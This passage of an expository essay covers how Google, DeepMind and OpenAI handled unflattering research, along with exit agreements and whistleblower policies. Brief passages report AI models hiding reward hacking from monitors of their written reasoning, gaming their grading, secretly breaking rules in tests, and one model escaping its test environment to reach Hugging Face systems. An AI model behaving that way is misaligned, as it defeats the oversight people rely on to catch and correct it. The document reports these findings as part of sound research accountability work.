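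The Reuters reporters also obtained correspondence on particular papers, and found that in at least three cases Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One paper studied recommendation systems, the kind of software that picks the next video on YouTube. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone," but added that they need not hide the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns that such systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarization. The published version says instead that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content." The authors also removed all references to Google products, and the final paper does not credit Google researchers.

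Another paper, on how AI might learn to understand a foreign language, had mentioned mistakes by Google Translate. After reviewers intervened, it said only, in separate sentences, that the researchers had used Google Translate and that they had corrected inaccurate translations. A third group had shown that a language model could reproduce private data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The group and reviewers exchanged more than a hundred emails about the paper. The researchers eventually dropped a passage on how such disclosures might infringe copyright or break European privacy law, and Google let them publish.

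Google's intervention in the recommendation paper was much worse than its intervention in the Harry Potter paper. The Harry Potter paper kept its scientific result but lost a legal opinion that computer scientists were not especially qualified to give, though readers might have wanted to know about the risk. The final text of the recommendation paper turned a warning about the technology into an account of its benefits. Mitchell, who was still at Google, told Reuters that if researchers could not publish suitable work for reasons unrelated to good peer review, "then we're getting into a serious problem of censorship."

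Dean defended the company by saying that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Three altered papers are a small share of that total, but it leaves out any papers that reviewers stopped and any studies that researchers decided not to start. Some researchers probably chose an easier topic because they had to consult lawyers and publicists before pursuing a sensitive one.

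Journals also withhold reviewers' names from authors, so Google's refusal to identify its reviewers was less unusual than Gebru made it sound. But a journal sends authors the comments in writing and lets them answer. Its editor doesn't sell the product under study, and an author it rejects can submit to another journal. Google gave Gebru the objections orally, did not respond to her answer, and claimed authority over publication anywhere.

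### What Google changed

In a December 2020 statement about Gebru's paper, Dean said Google was working to improve its review process because "too many checks and balances can become cumbersome." This was an odd reason to give, since the protesters had mostly objected to censorship and secrecy. Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a letter condemning the company, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised an investigation. SouthGATV's *How one employee’s exit shook Google and the AI industry*, a reprint of a CNN article, describes months of departures and a reshuffle of the division's leaders.

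Google finished its investigation in February 2021 without publishing the findings. Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, told staff at a meeting that month that Google was testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risk and guide its authors through review. Reuters, which heard a recording, reported that Google planned to introduce the questionnaire by midyear and that most papers would need no extra vetting.

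A questionnaire lets authors know earlier how much trouble to expect. That would have helped Gebru, who learned of the objections only after she had submitted her paper. But the questionnaire gives authors no way to appeal, and managers with a stake in the product still decide. The dispute also led Andrew Ng, a cofounder of Google Brain, to propose his own rules for research inside companies.

### DeepMind's tighter rules

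Google merged Brain with DeepMind, its London laboratory, in 2023. DeepMind had built its reputation on published science, above all AlphaFold, a system that more than two million researchers have used to predict the shapes of proteins. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made publication much harder. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described stricter vetting, more bureaucracy, and a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers that DeepMind considered strategically important. Some researchers said they could not publish certain work at all, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

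Much of this was about competition, because Google had published the research behind the design that most modern language models use, and rivals had built successful products on it. Keeping a valuable training method private for six months is normal business practice. The delay is no longer than the University of Toronto normally allowed drug sponsors after the Olivieri case, although Toronto did not let sponsors suppress results altogether. However, a six-month delay does more harm in AI than in medicine, because Google may have replaced the model by the time anyone reads about its faults.

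The scientists also said DeepMind had held back research showing Google's models performing worse than others, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. They said it had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models too. A company that cared only about looking good would presumably have published the work on OpenAI, but the managers may have wanted to avoid provoking OpenAI into publishing weaknesses in Google's models. Because the research was held back, people using either company's products did not hear about the problems.

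DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research outside the company. It did not deny in this reply that it had blocked particular papers. The scientists' accounts are also hard to test, because the newspaper had few sources and a researcher whose paper fails review may be too quick to blame commercial motives.

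Researchers who dislike such rules can leave, and many have. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff. In spring 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. A quarter of those who had left in the previous year went to Anthropic. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules. But it also coincided with very large pay offers from Meta and Microsoft and the chance to own stock in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public, and DeepMind staff told Nolan that the pay and stock mattered. One former engineer complained mainly about having to "build products for Google" after joining what had seemed like a research laboratory.

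The leadership also changed in August 2026, when Dean left to start a company and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's cofounder, handed daily control of the laboratory to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer.

### Faults that Google has published

Google's researchers still publish unflattering results about its models. Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, which studies how these systems work internally, posts informal updates on Gemini, the company's main model family. For one update, the team asked a model to speed up a piece of code and used an automated grader to count how often the model cheated.

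In October 2026 DeepMind researchers reported that bad advice from users could seriously mislead AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 67.4 percent of the tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, but only 36.0 percent when the researchers added plausible but wrong suggestions. A warning to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss, according to EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026). The managers who vet papers evidently don't block every finding that makes Gemini look bad, although Google was already selling a newer generation of models by then.

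On October 13, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) acknowledged a mistake in Google's training. Models like Gemini write out their reasoning before they answer, and people monitor this text for signs of misbehavior. Training rewards a model for solutions that pass automatic checks, but the model sometimes finds a shortcut that passes the checks without doing the task, which engineers call reward hacking. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well.

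Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, found that the model mentioned its shortcuts, or hacks, less often as training went on. Words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent over the run. Features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26 percent more common, so the model was probably cheating more while mentioning it less. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run after Google had fixed the problem, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

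This is an unwelcome finding. Google told the public that its own error had taught a model to hide its cheating, and that a monitor who relied on the written reasoning would have missed over a third of the hacks by the end. Other laboratories can use the result to avoid the same mistake. Dragan and Popa also reported that Argon itself had, in rare cases, tried to game its grading during training.

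Still, the result was less damaging to Google than the papers of 2020 might have been. The run was small, and no part of it went into a product. The result also supports Google's existing policy of not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. Google chose to release it in its own safety report, so no researcher had to fight for its publication. Gebru's paper, by contrast, criticized a technology that Google Search already used, and the drafts that reviewers softened dealt with YouTube and Google Translate.

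## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 Right to Warn letter

Within days of leaving Google, Timnit Gebru gave her account of it on Twitter. Until May 2024, by contrast, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement clause, a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. People who signed could not reveal that the clause existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose equity they had already earned. Kelsey Piper broke the story for Vox on May 17, and Willison (2024) quoted the main passage on his blog the same day.

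### How the agreements worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, in the form of holding company units that vested on a schedule. The agreements granting these units required anyone who left to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep them, including vested units, which employees normally think of as their own.

A person who signs a release of claims ordinarily gives up the right to sue. The release OpenAI presented to departing staff also contained the lifelong ban on criticism. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a forum post that gathered the coverage, called this "a trick." An employee who read the grant agreement carefully would have known to expect a release but not what else would be in it, which is less notice than the AAUP's limitations clause requires.

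Piper's second story also described two cases in which people had only seven days to decide before the exit documents expired, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

Suppose an engineer earned $300,000 a year in salary and vested $500,000 a year in units. After four years, the engineer would have received $1.2 million in salary before tax and would hold units worth $2 million. Signing the release would cost no money, while refusing would put the $2 million at risk. Even if the engineer saw only a one in ten chance that OpenAI would cancel the units, the expected loss would be $200,000. An engineer who signed could still lose any unsold units by giving a critical interview years later. OpenAI could also block former employees from selling their units without canceling them, and because the company was private, there was no stock market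 to sell them on.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign its exit agreement. He risked nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He refused before the press coverage, when he had good reason to think he had lost the money. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox in comments repeated by Business Insider that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual."

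The secrecy term also made it hard to interpret former employees' statements and silence. If a former researcher never commented on OpenAI's safety work, readers could not tell whether the researcher was satisfied with it or had signed the agreement. Cullen O'Keefe, who left around that time, announced that he had no non-disparagement obligation to OpenAI, but only someone who hadn't signed could offer that reassurance. A former OpenAI researcher advising a legislator in 2023 might have stood to lose millions of dollars by criticizing the company and been unable to disclose it. This was the kind of inducement the AAUP's founders had worried about.

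### OpenAI's retreat

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized the day after the first story. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision for canceling equity, said he was embarrassed by it, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

Leaked documents soon cast doubt on Altman's claim that he hadn't known. He had signed incorporation papers for the holding company, dated April 10, 2023, that gave OpenAI sweeping power over former employees' equity. Gizmodo took this to suggest that he did know. His signature shows that he approved the power that made the threat possible, but he could have signed without studying every clause, so it doesn't prove that he knew how OpenAI was using that power on departing staff.

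OpenAI then wrote to its former employees, promising not to cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity. OpenAI also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses, except in mutual agreements, in which it had promised not to criticize the employee either.

Altman's point that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity is less reassuring than it sounds, because the company would not need to carry out the threat if it persuaded people to sign and keep quiet. OpenAI's reversal also left the confidentiality agreements in place, so a former researcher could now say that the company had been careless but still could not publish the internal test result that showed it.

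### Anthropic's severance terms

People soon asked about contracts at other companies, and Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, answered that summer on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied vested equity to a promise not to criticize the company, but had routinely put non-disparagement terms into its severance agreements and into some employment contracts outside the United States. He said these terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing them since June 1. He added that anyone who had signed them could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people with safety concerns.

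McCandlish also said he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the agreements he had seen plainly forbade signers to reveal the clause. After being pressed, McCandlish wrote in a follow-up, collected in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered confidential agreements, which came close to conceding Habryka's point.

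Anthropic's terms were less coercive than OpenAI's. Severance is usually extra money, so a departing employee who turns it down keeps everything already earned, whereas OpenAI had threatened to take back pay for work already done. The public still loses about as much, because a secret promise hides a former employee's views whether the company obtained it with an offer or a threat. Wheaton College's confidential agreement to part with Larycia Hawkins had the same drawback.

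### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI. Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all former employees, signed by name, and four current and two former employees signed anonymously. The two from Google DeepMind were Ramana Kumar, a former employee, and Neel Nanda, who had previously worked at Anthropic and was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

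The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' dangers that the public doesn't, have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell anyone else, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. That leaves employees among the few people who can hold the companies to account. The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
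2. They will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organization.
3. They will support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with those same bodies or with the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. They will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

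The last principle goes furthest, because it would sometimes protect a leak. But the signatories accepted that once a company had the kind of anonymous process they described, employees should use it first. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public. A company could therefore weaken the case for leaks by building a process its staff trusted.

The letter protects warnings about risk rather than research in general, so none of this amounts to academic freedom. It would probably cover a finding that a model deceives its users. It would give less protection to the unflattering comparisons that DeepMind scientists said they could not publish, unless those also pointed to a danger.

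In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Casey Newton complained that the group offered few details. Kokotajlo's one specific allegation in The New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Newton acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges were so thin. Still, readers could not tell whether a signatory had damning evidence or only a general worry. An independent body like the one the letter proposed could have examined the evidence without publishing it. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial."

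### Dangers that break no law

The Right to Warn letter said that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity," while many of the risks that worried its signatories were not yet regulated. An accountant who finds false entries in a company's books can report a crime, but a researcher in 2024 who thought a company had tested a new model too hastily would have struggled to name a law it had broken.

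Sayidali and colleagues explain that the gap arises because the United States has separate, limited whistleblower laws instead of a single one. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only from government employees. For private employees, federal protection generally depends on the type of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of legal violations.

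They give an example from 2026, when an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government agency.

Limiting protection to reports of illegal acts gives courts a fairly firm way to distinguish a whistleblower from an employee who lost an argument about a product launch. Without that limit, judges would have to decide which predictions of danger were reasonable in a field where experts disagree widely, though they already apply the "substantial and specific" test to government employees, some of whom also work on technical questions. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing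 whistleblower protections on different grounds, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. States and Congress have since taken up the problem, starting with California's SB 53.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 the dispute turned to whether OpenAI had broken the law. Whistleblowers had written to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and The Washington Post obtained the letter. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, the letter alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements could penalize workers for raising concerns with federal regulators, and that they made workers waive their right to the federal payments given to whistleblowers whose reports lead to penalties.

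The complaint had a stronger legal basis than a warning about future AI systems, and the whistleblowers did not have to show that any model was dangerous. SEC rules forbid companies to obstruct people who want to report to the agency, so the wording of a contract can be a violation even if the company never enforces it.

No outcome of the complaint is publicly known. The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential unless it brings a case, so the lack of an announcement doesn't show whether it investigated.

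### The policies companies have published

OpenAI (2026) says it opened an anonymous reporting line in April 2024, a month before the Vox story. In October 2024, it became the first leading AI company to publish a whistleblowing policy. In that three-page document, OpenAI (2024) told staff to report suspected misconduct and said they should not have to fear reprisal. OpenAI replaced it with a thirteen-page version on January 12, 2026.

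OpenAI's new policy (OpenAI, 2026) bans retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, including AI safety concerns that involve no breach of law or policy. Staff may report to a government agency or to Congress without telling OpenAI first. But the policy lists only public bodies as outside authorities, and it classes unauthorized disclosure to third parties, "including media leaks," as misconduct. It mentions protection for going public only in an appendix on European Union law, where the protection applies in limited circumstances. The Right to Warn signatories had asked for a way to report concerns to an independent organization as well as to regulators, and for freedom to go public when other routes failed.

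OpenAI also has a weaker process for safety concerns than for misconduct. A report of misconduct can lead to an investigation in which investigators gather documents and interview witnesses. For a safety concern, OpenAI's Compliance team consults experts and asks whether "the right decision makers" are acting on enough information. It may refer the matter to a committee of the board, or conclude that the concern is about a business decision the proper people have already made. If a researcher reported that managers had blocked a paper on a model's faults, Compliance could find that the proper managers made the decision and close the matter. It could do so without asking whether the paper was sound, which the researcher's peers would judge at a university.

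The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit, had sent OpenAI its criticisms of the first policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged that the revision at least partly met eight of the nonprofit's thirteen recommendations and called it the most comprehensive policy at any leading AI company. It also found no right of appeal, no published data on how the system performs, and no wording that clearly makes the promises legally binding. The policy may give at-will employees who rely on it no right to sue beyond what statutes already provide.

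Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), but told the institute it planned to share more. It published one the next month. The policy covers only breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its commitments on testing and safeguarding more capable models. Staff can report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then the cofounder Jared Kaplan, and reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president. Anthropic also promised internal and external reviews of how well the system works. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) praised the company for acting without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That praise is generous, since SB 53 was about to take effect and AIWI had been campaigning for publication since July.

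Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs by late January 2026. One company, which The Information did not name, answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Publication at least lets staff read the rules without asking for them. AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes a survey in which one insider found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using them. These are anonymous remarks from people who chose to answer, so they don't show how common such fears are.

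The fear of retaliation has some basis. AIWI reports that 95 percent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first complained inside their company. Most whistleblowers start there, which explains much of that figure, but an employer can also retaliate more easily when it knows about a complaint.

Retaliation is hard to prove, too. In January 2026, the month of the new policy, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied. Because she had no tenure, OpenAI could fire her without first proving the charge to anyone.

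## OpenAI and research that reflected badly on the company, 2023 to 2025

The exit agreements limited what people could say after they left OpenAI. Helen Toner, Miles Brundage and Tom Cunningham had problems over what they published, or hoped to publish, while they were still part of OpenAI. OpenAI didn't fire any of them over their research, and Toner's is the only case in which outsiders know of a particular paper that the chief executive objected to.

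### Helen Toner's paper

Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). From 2021 she also sat, unpaid, on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI. In October 2023 she and her coauthors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. Its main idea, as CSET summarizes it, is the costly signal, a statement or action that will harm the sender if it backs down. For example, a company that publicly promises to test its models will damage its reputation if it skips the tests. Two of the paper's three case studies are about governments and armed forces. The third, about companies releasing large language models, contains the passage that caused the trouble.

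Toner and her coauthors criticized the hype around OpenAI's ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" on safety that it may have started. Anthropic held back its own chatbot, Claude, until ChatGPT was out. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, they wrote that this delay showed Anthropic's "willingness to avoid exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to spur. On their theory, holding back a product is more convincing than a press release because it costs the company sales.

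OpenAI could reasonably have disputed this, because whether Anthropic waited out of caution is much harder to establish than when the two chatbots came out. Altman's reported objection, however, was about regulators rather than accuracy. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023), he worried that any criticism from a director while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI might lead regulators to conclude that the company had deeper problems. Futurism, relaying a New York Times report, describes an email in which he reprimanded Toner and said the paper had put OpenAI at risk.

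Altman then spoke to other directors separately. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said he told some of them that another director, Tasha McCauley, had said "Helen's obviously got to go." McCauley rejected that description. OpenAI said this account "significantly differs" from Altman's memory of the conversations. But Bloomberg also reported that he later offered to apologize publicly for misrepresenting directors' views, which is hard to reconcile with a complete denial.

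The board fired Altman on November 17, 2023. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit, he returned within days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Toner lost her seat because the attempt to remove Altman failed, not because of her paper. In an interview reported by Hetzner (2024) in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, she said that the directors were already "talking pretty seriously" about firing him when the paper appeared, and that the paper mattered because he lied to her colleagues about it. In testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she traced the decision to fire Altman to concerns that Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a fellow director, had confided to her (Fortune, 2026).

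Sutskever, who helped remove Altman, also disliked the paper. He testified in October 2025 that it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it, and that he had at one point supported asking her to leave the board. A regulator would take criticism from a director more seriously than the same criticism from an outsider. But OpenAI had chosen a scholar of AI policy for its board, and she could hardly study AI policy without comparing AI companies.

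Georgetown published the paper, so OpenAI had no chance to review it. Altman's reasoning would have applied at least as strongly to a paper by OpenAI's own staff. Large AI companies usually face investigations or lawsuits, so a manager who accepted this reasoning would nearly always have grounds to withhold research.

### Why Miles Brundage left

Brundage had been at OpenAI for more than six years, first as a policy researcher and then as head of policy research. By October 2024 he was advising its executives and board on "AGI readiness," or how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence. He left that month, as many others were also leaving. Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had gone by August.

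In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, "and its outputs reviewed from so many different angles," that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me." He also lacked time for research he cared about, and he thought some of it would have more effect if he did it outside the industry. He did not call this censorship. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules and thought some limits on company researchers were reasonable, but for him they had "become too much."

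His other reasons had little to do with publishing. He wanted to be less biased, because it is hard to judge an organization fairly while working with its people every day, and he thought the public was right to be wary of policy ideas from people with money at stake. He had also done much of what he set out to do. He had told the executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to fix, and he believed he could do more to prepare the rest of the world from outside. He found it difficult to say which reason mattered most. Later news stories mostly repeated the complaint about publishing, which made his departure sound more like a protest than it was.

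OpenAI doesn't seem to have stopped him from publishing unwelcome views when he left. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, though he doubted that OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He thanked Altman, among many others, for input on earlier versions of the post. OpenAI also offered him money and early access to its models for his next project, and the offer gave the company no right to review what he published. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to.

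Brundage didn't say which papers he had been unable to publish, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers were protecting trade secrets, protecting OpenAI's reputation, or just slow.

OpenAI disbanded Brundage's team when he left. The economic research team, which had been part of his team until shortly before, moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's first chief economist. The remaining members went to other teams. One colleague resigned soon afterward and wrote on Slack that she could no longer see a place for herself at OpenAI doing that kind of policy research. A reorganization like this can end a line of research without anyone forbidding it.

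### Tom Cunningham and the economics team

Cunningham was one of Chatterji's economists. According to METR's *Tom Cunningham*, he worked at Facebook and Twitter before joining OpenAI, where he coauthored research on how people use ChatGPT. He left in September 2025. That December, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, such as job losses.

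In a farewell message to colleagues, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm," according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* makes this sound harsher, saying Cunningham accused the team of acting like a "propaganda arm," which is Landymore's own phrase.

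Much of the story depends on people WIRED didn't name. Four sources said OpenAI had grown more guarded about unfavorable findings and at least two members of its economics team had quit as a result. An economist who had worked with OpenAI said the company was increasingly publishing work that glorified its own technology. These people may well have been in a position to know, but neither Landymore nor Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* mentions a specific study that OpenAI blocked.

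Gizmodo, citing WIRED, says that Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Lehane made his name in damage control for President Bill Clinton and later worked for Airbnb and Coinbase. An executive with that job has an obvious interest in how a study of unemployment comes across, whether or not he comments on drafts.

OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the scope of the team's work, according to the WIRED summary quoted by CleanTechnica (2025). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, had answered staff more fully on Slack soon after Cunningham left. He wrote that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but also "build solutions," because it was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world." He argued that because OpenAI put AI into the world, it had to take responsibility for the outcomes.

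Kwon's argument makes sense for faults that OpenAI can fix. If researchers find that ChatGPT flatters its users, the company should retrain it as well as publish the result. But OpenAI can't do much by itself about a fall in hiring of junior programmers. If a study of that problem had to wait for a solution, the legislators who could act on it might go without the numbers for years. A university economist can publish an estimate of job losses without proposing a solution.

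### How research can disappear before review

Google gave Timnit Gebru its order after she had finished a paper. The complaints at OpenAI suggest that a company can avoid such confrontations by steering research before a paper is finished.

A researcher at an AI company who wanted to study job losses would need a manager to approve the staff time and someone to grant access to customer data, and might also need a lawyer's advice before drafting anything. The study could fail at any of these steps for an ordinary reason. The manager might have more urgent projects, or the data request might go unanswered for a month. A colleague might suggest studying how AI changes work instead of which jobs it eliminates. Researchers notice which proposals are approved easily and stop making the others.

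Suppose a team proposes twenty studies, ten of which seem likely to embarrass the company. Managers approve the other ten and four of the embarrassing ones, and the publication reviewers pass all fourteen papers. About 71 percent of the published papers are unlikely to embarrass the company, compared with half of the proposed studies, but an auditor who examined the publication review would find no rejections. If the researchers respond by proposing only four embarrassing studies the next year, the managers will have no rejections on file either.

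This would leave a wronged researcher with very little on which to base a complaint. Charles Curran had a hearing and a transcript, and Nancy Olivieri had letters from Apotex threatening legal action. But an economist whose proposal stalled still has a job, so there is no dismissal to appeal and probably nothing that a court would call retaliation. Resignations may be the only outward sign, and people can resign for several reasons at once, as Brundage's post shows.

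Professors can have similar trouble with funding agencies, but they can apply elsewhere if a grant application fails. An economist who wants to study ChatGPT's customers in detail, however, needs OpenAI's data.

### What would count as evidence

None of this proves that OpenAI suppressed anything. Managers in any research group turn down ideas because the data are poor or someone else has already answered the question, and from outside those decisions would look much like suppression.

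The most useful evidence would be a dated list of every study that staff proposed, including those they dropped and why. Outside economists could grade the proposals for quality without knowing their outcomes, then check whether studies that might embarrass the company were dropped more often or delayed longer than equally good studies that would not. Early drafts would also help. Reuters reporters could show that Google's review had changed a paper's meaning because they learned what an earlier draft had contained. OpenAI or people willing to leak would have to supply such records.

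The public evidence is weaker and mixed. OpenAI's *A research agenda for assessing the economic impacts of code generation models* (2022) invited outside researchers to help study how the company's programming model would affect workers and businesses. OpenAI listed that paper on its website under "Publication," but listed three of its 2026 economics reports under "Global Affairs," the name of Lehane's department: *Modeling an AI jobs transition*, *Mapping Europe's AI Workforce Opportunity* and *How workers are unlocking new ways of working*. Those labels fit Cunningham's complaint, but they could just reflect how someone organized the website.

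Anthropic has published gloomier economic research. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three possible futures. In the most extreme, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. But this is a scenario, not a measurement of job losses, and it doesn't embarrass Anthropic much, because the company already presents itself as the one that warns people about AI.

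There may also have been few job losses to report. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that early evidence did not show "a simple displacement pattern." The Yale Budget Lab, an independent research center, found no clear effect on employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. An economics team with complete freedom might have published a similar conclusion.

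OpenAI has since made its work somewhat easier to check. In October 2026 it released data, described in its paper *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), on how people in nearly 100 countries use ChatGPT for 165 kinds of work activity. Outside economists can match these figures with other economic data and ask questions that OpenAI's team didn't. But ChatGPT use alone still doesn't show who lost a job, and OpenAI decided what to release.

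### Unflattering research that OpenAI published

OpenAI did publish a good deal of research that made it or its products look bad during and after these disputes:

- In March 2025 its researchers reported that punishing a model for writing about its plans to cheat could teach it to hide the plans and go on cheating. Google later produced the same effect by accident.
- The same month, a study with the MIT Media Lab found that the people who used ChatGPT most each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it.
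- In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, reported that OpenAI's models sometimes secretly broke rules or withheld information in tests.
- OpenAI also introduced GDPval that September, a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher than any OpenAI model.
- In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With about 800 million weekly users, that was more than a million people.
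- The April 2026 jobs report sorted 921 occupations, covering 148 million American jobs, partly by their risk of automation.

OpenAI, then, did publish some results that made it look bad. Several of them came with the sort of solution Kwon wanted. OpenAI and Apollo had a training method that greatly reduced the secret rule-breaking, and OpenAI published the suicide figures while announcing that a newer model handled such conversations better. GDPval is an exception, since a competitor won and OpenAI had no remedy to announce. It also measured how close AI was to doing professionals' work, which makes it harder to believe that OpenAI wanted to keep the whole subject of jobs quiet. WIRED's sources could still be right that OpenAI was reluctant to publish estimates of how many people AI was putting out of work. The April report doesn't settle that, because a company can more easily publish a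 forecast of which occupations are at risk than a count of people who have already lost their jobs.

Cunningham joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' safety claims. METR's contacts with OpenAI's staff figured in OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026.

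## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

Miles Brundage and Tom Cunningham resigned from OpenAI. About a year after Cunningham left, the company fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on the safety of its models. Korbak and Balesni had disagreed with the company over what they told safety researchers elsewhere, and Wang had disagreed with it over an executive's email. OpenAI did not block an unwelcome paper in these cases, and none of the three says it did.

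### The Hugging Face breach

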